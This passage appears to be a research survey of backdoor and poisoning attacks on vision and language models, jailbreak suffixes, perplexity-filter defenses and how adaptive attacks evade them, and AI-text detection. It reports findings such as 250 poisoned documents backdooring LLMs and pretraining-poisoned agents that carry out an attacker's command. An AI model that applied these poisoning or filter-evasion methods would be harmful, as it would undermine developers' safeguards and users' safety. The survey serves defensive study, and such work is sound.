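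*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CTRL, which replaces the patch with a faint repeating pattern spread over the whole picture. A person can't see the pattern, and it survives cropping because every part of the picture contains it. On ImageNet-100, CTRL succeeded on 20.4% to 39.2% of pictures, depending on the training method, compared with 5.5% to 10.2% for the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. This comparison probably understates how well the patch attack works. Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, and their 7.6% for the patch attack on BYOL is far below the 29% that Saha and colleagues reported.

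Li and colleagues also gave a mathematical account of why such attacks work. Let x be a picture from the target category, r the trigger, and x* the poisoned picture. A plus sign marks the second view. Suppose that the features of the poisoned picture are a mixture, f(x*) = (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where α is the trigger's share. Training maximizes the similarity of the two views, which expands to

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

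The first term aligns the two views of the dog, and the second aligns the two views of the trigger. The last term pulls the trigger and the dog toward each other, which creates the backdoor. These methods are useful because they give similar features to different views of a picture, and the backdoor exploits this same property.

The formula does not fully account for the one-view experiment. When only one view contains the trigger, the formula still has a term linking the trigger to the dog, yet the attack nearly failed. Li and colleagues add that the effect is strong only if the network represents the trigger well in both views, which may explain why the attack was so weak.

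### How many poisons a larger data set would need

Saha and colleagues suggested that in a much larger data set, an attacker might need to poison only a few hundred pictures, not half of a category. This would be true if success depended on the number of poisoned pictures rather than their share of the data, but they did not test it. In two experiments on the full ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures, they poisoned 0.1% of the data. In the first, they poisoned every training picture of Rottweilers. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, and many other pictures were misclassified as similar breeds such as Dobermans. In the second, they poisoned a tenth of the pictures in each of ten cat categories, and five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats.

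The best evidence on this point comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

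The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, a share about 20 times smaller than for the smallest. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

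This supports the guess about pictures only by analogy, because the medium, the training method and the attack all differ. It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows program, tested whether a more harmful backdoor could survive the rest of a developer's training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text that models first learn from, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest, with 600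 million, did so on 13.1%. With the other trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the difference between them comes from their size. Poisoning 0.1% of that text takes far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues used in their 2025 study. But the largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens (word fragments), close to the 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents.

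### Backdoors in vision transformers

While Saha was finishing the PhD, image recognition was moving from convolutional networks to vision transformers. A convolutional network processes a picture starting from small neighborhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses self-attention, which updates each patch with information from all the others, using weights that depend on the picture. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) first reported that the known attacks also work on transformers. It was published as *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), with Saha and Soroush Abbasi Koohpayegani as joint second authors.

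They used the full ImageNet with 600 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the data, and retrained only each network's last layer. The attacks were BadNets, the hidden-trigger attack and WaNet, which warps the whole image. Each figure is an average over ten pairs of categories.

| Network | Type | Success rate, hidden-trigger attack | Average over three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 34.8% | 39.8% |
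| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0% | 43.6% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 81.6% | 59.9% |
| PatchConv | Convolutional with attention | 38.4% | 40.0% |
| ResMLP | No attention or convolution | 23.2% | 26.0% |

Subramanya and colleagues call the standard vision transformer the least robust design, although CaiT did slightly worse on average. They suspected self-attention, because it allows a single patch to dominate the result. To test this, they replaced a small transformer's self-attention with layers whose mixing weights stay fixed after training, and trained both versions from scratch. The average attack success rate fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%. The lower accuracy probably does not fully explain the added resistance, because the least accurate network in the study, a small convolutional one, was easier to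 attack than ResMLP.

Attention also helps the defender. Heatmap methods estimate which part of a picture most influenced a network's answer. In a transformer with a hidden-trigger backdoor, the heatmap usually picked out the trigger, even though the network had never seen it in training. The defense covers that spot with a black square and classifies the picture again:

| Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
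|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |

On ResNet50, the black square usually missed the trigger and often covered something useful. Subramanya and colleagues measured the overlap between square and trigger on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.04 for ResNet50. Transformers and convolutional networks need different heatmap methods, which might explain the gap, but three methods all failed on a smaller convolutional network in the 2022 version. On ViT-Base, covering the trigger raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 21.4% to 66%.

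Training the transformer with its most influential patches removed strengthened the defense further, lowering the attack's success rate after blocking to 8%. The defense doubles the time needed to classify a picture and works best when the defender knows the trigger's approximate size. It did little against WaNet, which has no patch to cover. Blocking lowered WaNet's success rate from 41.8% to 36.0%, compared with 39.6% when a random spot was blocked. Because the defense covers only one region, an attacker who knew about it could perhaps get around it with several small triggers.

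Other researchers reached compatible results. Yuan (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, found transformers more vulnerable to patches than to triggers blended into the whole picture. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), by Khoa Doan, Yingjie Lao and colleagues, bases a defense on a different property: altering a picture's patches affects a transformer's answers differently when a trigger is present. Such specialized defenses matter because defenses that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on transformers, according to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports an attack that succeeds more often and avoids detection better than earlier attacks designed for transformers.

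### The 2023 workshop on backdoors

Saha helped organize a workshop called "Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly" (BUGS) at the NeurIPS conference in New Orleans on 15 December 2023. The ten organizers also included Doan, Lao, Micah Goldblum and Saha's postdoctoral adviser, Tom Goldstein.

The "good" in the title refers to backdoors that people plant for useful purposes. On the website of the 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Backdoors in Deep Learning*, the organizers give watermarking as the main example. A company can plant a secret trigger in its own model or data set. If a rival's model later responds to that trigger, the company has evidence of copying. The website also mentions watermarks for language-model text, which Saha was working on by then. Another use is the trapdoor, a weakness added deliberately to defend against adversarial attacks.

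Most of Saha's work on backdoors concerned images, but four of the talks were about language models. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich spoke on poisoning the human feedback used to train a model, so that a trigger works as a universal jailbreak. Jun Yan presented a backdoor for models trained to follow instructions, Zhen Xiang presented one that targets step-by-step reasoning, and Bo Li of the University of Illinois discussed the broader implications of backdoors in language models.

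## Jailbreak defenses and other language model research, from 2023

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. It searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, and some found on freely downloadable models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Using such a suffix is an evasion attack, so it needs no backdoor.

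Two months later, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested whether kinds of defense familiar from image recognition would stop these suffixes. Saha was the eighth of ten authors.

### Limiting the attacker's computing budget

Studies of attacks on image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker may change a picture, so that people won't notice the change. That limit makes little sense for a chatbot, because nobody inspects the prompts. An attacker has no reason to hide the suffix and can make it almost as long as they like.

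Jain and colleagues instead limit the attacker's computation, measured in model evaluations. An attack on an image classifier can succeed after one evaluation. The suffix search used 513,000 evaluations across two models, and they estimate that such text attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Because text attacks already require so much computation, a defense that only multiplies the amount needed may still be worth having.

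They also favor gray-box settings, in which the attacker can't see key parts of the system, such as the defense or the model's weights. Companies like OpenAI keep their weights secret. Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The researchers note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID already owe much of their security to secret model parameters, but they acknowledge that attackers have beaten detectors for adversarial images in gray-box settings too.

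### Perplexity filters

Gibberish has high perplexity, so an obvious defense is to reject any prompt that a language model finds too surprising. A prompt X passes the filter if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T$$

Here |X| is the number of tokens in the prompt, p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it, and T is the threshold. The left side is the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. A token with a surprise of 3 had a probability of about 5%, and one with a surprise of 9 had a probability of about one in 8,000.

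Suppose a prompt has 80 fluent tokens that average 3 and a gibberish suffix of 20 tokens that average 9. The fluent tokens bring the prompt's overall average down to 4.2, so it passes a threshold of 5. A windowed filter instead checks the prompt in chunks of, for example, ten tokens. The last two chunks average 9, so the filter catches the suffix.

Jain and colleagues set T at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of harmful requests without suffixes. The filter therefore lets plainly worded harmful requests through by design and relies on the model to refuse them. The simple version missed 1% of the suffix attacks on one of five models and none on the other four, and the windowed version missed none.

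The simple filter also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. For one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues say that rejecting about one in ten harmless queries would be untenable. They suggest passing flagged prompts to another defense instead of refusing them.

They also tried adaptive attacks, where the attacker knew about the filter. These could nearly always get past the simple version, but the windowed one still caught most of them because it was hard for the search program to find text that was both fluent and effective. In the most successful variant, the suffixes worked on 52% of requests with no filter in place, and 32% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues conclude that the defense succeeds even in a white-box setting, which is a stronger claim than those numbers support.

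### Paraphrasing, retokenization and adversarial training

The next two defenses alter every prompt before the model sees it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | No suffix | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% | not run |
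| Falcon | 78% | 70% | not run | 78% |

They also used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt, which usually kept the request but lost the exact string of tokens that made the suffix work. At best, this restores a model's normal behavior. Vicuna normally refuses nearly all harmful requests, so paraphrasing made it refuse them again, while Alpaca answers nearly all of them with or without a suffix. Alpaca still answered slightly fewer requests after paraphrasing, because ChatGPT refused to paraphrase some of them.

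Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered the prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues showed, in a single example, that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could defeat the defense. They expected this to be harder in a gray-box setting but did not test it.

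Retokenization changes how the software divides text into tokens without changing the words, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". An adversarial suffix may depend on particular tokens, while ordinary text should keep its meaning when split differently. Retokenization cut attack success to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco.

Retokenization also had drawbacks. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell from 54.4% to 47.6%. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because it had learned to refuse only normally tokenized requests. Retokenization did not help Falcon, but Falcon was a poor test because the suffixes did not jailbreak it. It answered 78% of harmful requests without a suffix and 70% with one.

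Adversarial training, the standard defense for image classifiers, exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. Researchers can generate new attacks on image classifiers at every training step, but a single text suffix that attacks a language model can take hours to find, even on several processors. Jain and colleagues therefore trained the model to refuse harmful prompts that people had written. Suffix attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, since the model was not trained on suffix attacks. When Jain and colleagues also trained the model away from specific harmful answers, it began repeating the same token in response to almost every prompt.

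The paper's conclusions changed between versions. In the first version's abstract, Jain and colleagues said they were surprised that filtering and preprocessing worked so much better than in vision, and took this as an early sign that defenses differ in strength between the two fields. In the revised abstract, they attribute the results to the weakness of current programs that search for attack text and the heavy computation these require. They leave open whether better programs will appear or whether these defenses really are stronger for language. The revision is easier to defend because all the main tests used one attack program.

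### How the defenses have held up

Better attacks appeared in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), which adapted five attacks to a perplexity filter. The strongest succeeded on 82% of harmful requests on average across ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. Boreiko and colleagues write that the low success rates of the 2023 adaptive attacks created "a false sense of security". Jonas Geiping, the paper's last author, had also worked on *Baseline Defenses*.

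The newer filter scores text by how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. Its threshold lets 99.9% of real text through, so it is much more lenient than the 2023 filters, which flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, and it leaves attackers more room. Consistent with the 2023 result, it still blocked the original suffix attack and the strongest newer one when the attacker had not adapted them. However, the suggestion that attackers would have great difficulty adapting has not held up.

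Like *Baseline Defenses*, Boreiko and colleagues measure the attacker's resources in computation, but they argue that a filter based on a full language model may look secure only because each attempt to beat it takes so much computation. The protection would then last only until someone finds a more efficient attack. *Baseline Defenses* treats the added computation as a real benefit, and it may be one against attackers with few resources.

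A more basic limitation of perplexity filters is that many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses with 100 such prompts on six open models. Their perplexity filter, which was similar to the 2023 ones, flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds, across 3,000 records.

They also tested a defense that makes seven rewritten copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the results. Average attack success was 16.0% with this defense and 13.3% with none, but the difference probably means little. The average was 11.5% with the perplexity filter, which detected nothing and so can't have changed the outcome. Gaps of two or three points could therefore easily be chance. The choice of model mattered far more. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while IBM's Granite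 4.1 complied with 56.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested paraphrasing against role-play prompts and disguised requests. Paraphrasing cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral. They ran 20 prompts per model, so the increase on Mistral is only two extra successes. The drop on Llama is doubtful too, because their scoring program counted some refusals as successes, especially for that model. Each model also paraphrased its own prompts, whereas the 2023 study used ChatGPT, which sometimes refused. In the same test, adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests cut success to 10% on Mistral and 5% on Llama.

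Many tools now available to developers use a trained model to judge whether a prompt or answer is harmful. *Broken-Token*, a 2025 paper on filtering disguised prompts, describes perplexity as a classical approach and contrasts it with tools such as Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. *DecipherGuard* (2025), however, applied ten kinds of jailbreak to 1,879 unsafe prompts and found that existing guardrails, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, became less effective.

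Perplexity is still useful for detecting the gibberish it was first meant to catch. Hu, Wu and colleagues refined the windowed filter to mark which tokens look adversarial in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. Their method uses the fact that such tokens tend to occur together, and it needs only one pass through a small language model.

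### Binoculars and AI-written text

Perplexity can also be a signal of AI-written text, since models tend to produce text that is predictable to other models. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) explains why this signal is unreliable on its own. Saha was the fifth of eight authors.

Their example is a passage that GPT-4 wrote when someone asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector sees the passage but not the request. The odd combination of words gives the passage high perplexity, so it looks like human writing. Binoculars corrects for this with a ratio:

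$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The numerator measures how surprising the text s is to a language model, M₁. The denominator, called cross-perplexity, measures how surprising one model's next-word predictions are to another, using M₁ and a similar model, M₂, on the same text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so dividing cancels much of its effect. Human writing averages about 1, and the detector labels anything below 0.901 as machine-written, including the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

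Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's text in news, stories and student essays, while wrongly flagging one human-written document in 10,000. It was not trained on any ChatGPT output. Hans and colleagues did not test it against people trying to avoid detection. They found that it classified three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written because language models have largely memorized them.

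In independent tests, how well Binoculars detects AI text depends heavily on how people used the AI. In *Gen-Review* (2025), it caught every peer review in a set written entirely by language models, though the paper warns that using it could lead to false accusations. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 72.7% of the AI text in a standard benchmark but only 34% of text that people and AI had written together. Its false positive rate on English web pages was between 3.0% and 4.9%, depending on the type of site. This is hundreds of times the rate in the original paper, although the rate depends on the threshold as well as the text.

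AI-rewritten text is even harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 0.1% of GPT-4's rewrites and none of GPT-5's. Binoculars and three similar detectors were also only modestly better than chance at ranking AI rewrites above human originals, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the result. A detector's high score on wholly AI-written text is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a human draft that a model has polished.

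### Watermarks, noisy training and passphrases

A developer can make a language model's text easier to detect by adding a watermark, which slightly biases the model's choice of words to leave a statistical pattern that software can find. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, including Saha, found that the pattern usually survived paraphrasing if the text was long enough. After people heavily rewrote the text, detecting the watermark took about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

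Saha was also a middle author of two papers on training and testing language models. *NEFTune* (2023), by Jain, Chiang and colleagues, adds random noise to the text's numerical representation during fine-tuning. This raised one Llama 2 model's AlpacaEval score from 29.8% to 64.7%. *Bring Your Own Data!* (2023), by Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, tests models without labeled questions. It alters ordinary text, for example by negating a sentence, and measures how the model's output changes.

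The most recent paper, from 2025, uses a language model's probabilities to make passwords. Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, list Saha, the fourth of five authors, as an independent researcher. The model writes a short phrase, such as "Paranoid corgi jumped over magical hat", and the software calculates its entropy:

$$H = -\log_2 P$$

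P is the probability that the model would produce that exact phrase. Perplexity uses the same probability but averages it over the number of tokens. For a password the total matters, because it determines how many guesses an attacker needs. The software rejects phrases with less than 47 bits of entropy, a threshold that corresponds to more than 100 trillion guesses. It also subtracts some entropy for each phrase it discards. The calculation assumes the attacker knows both the model and the prompt, so the security doesn't depend on keeping either secret.
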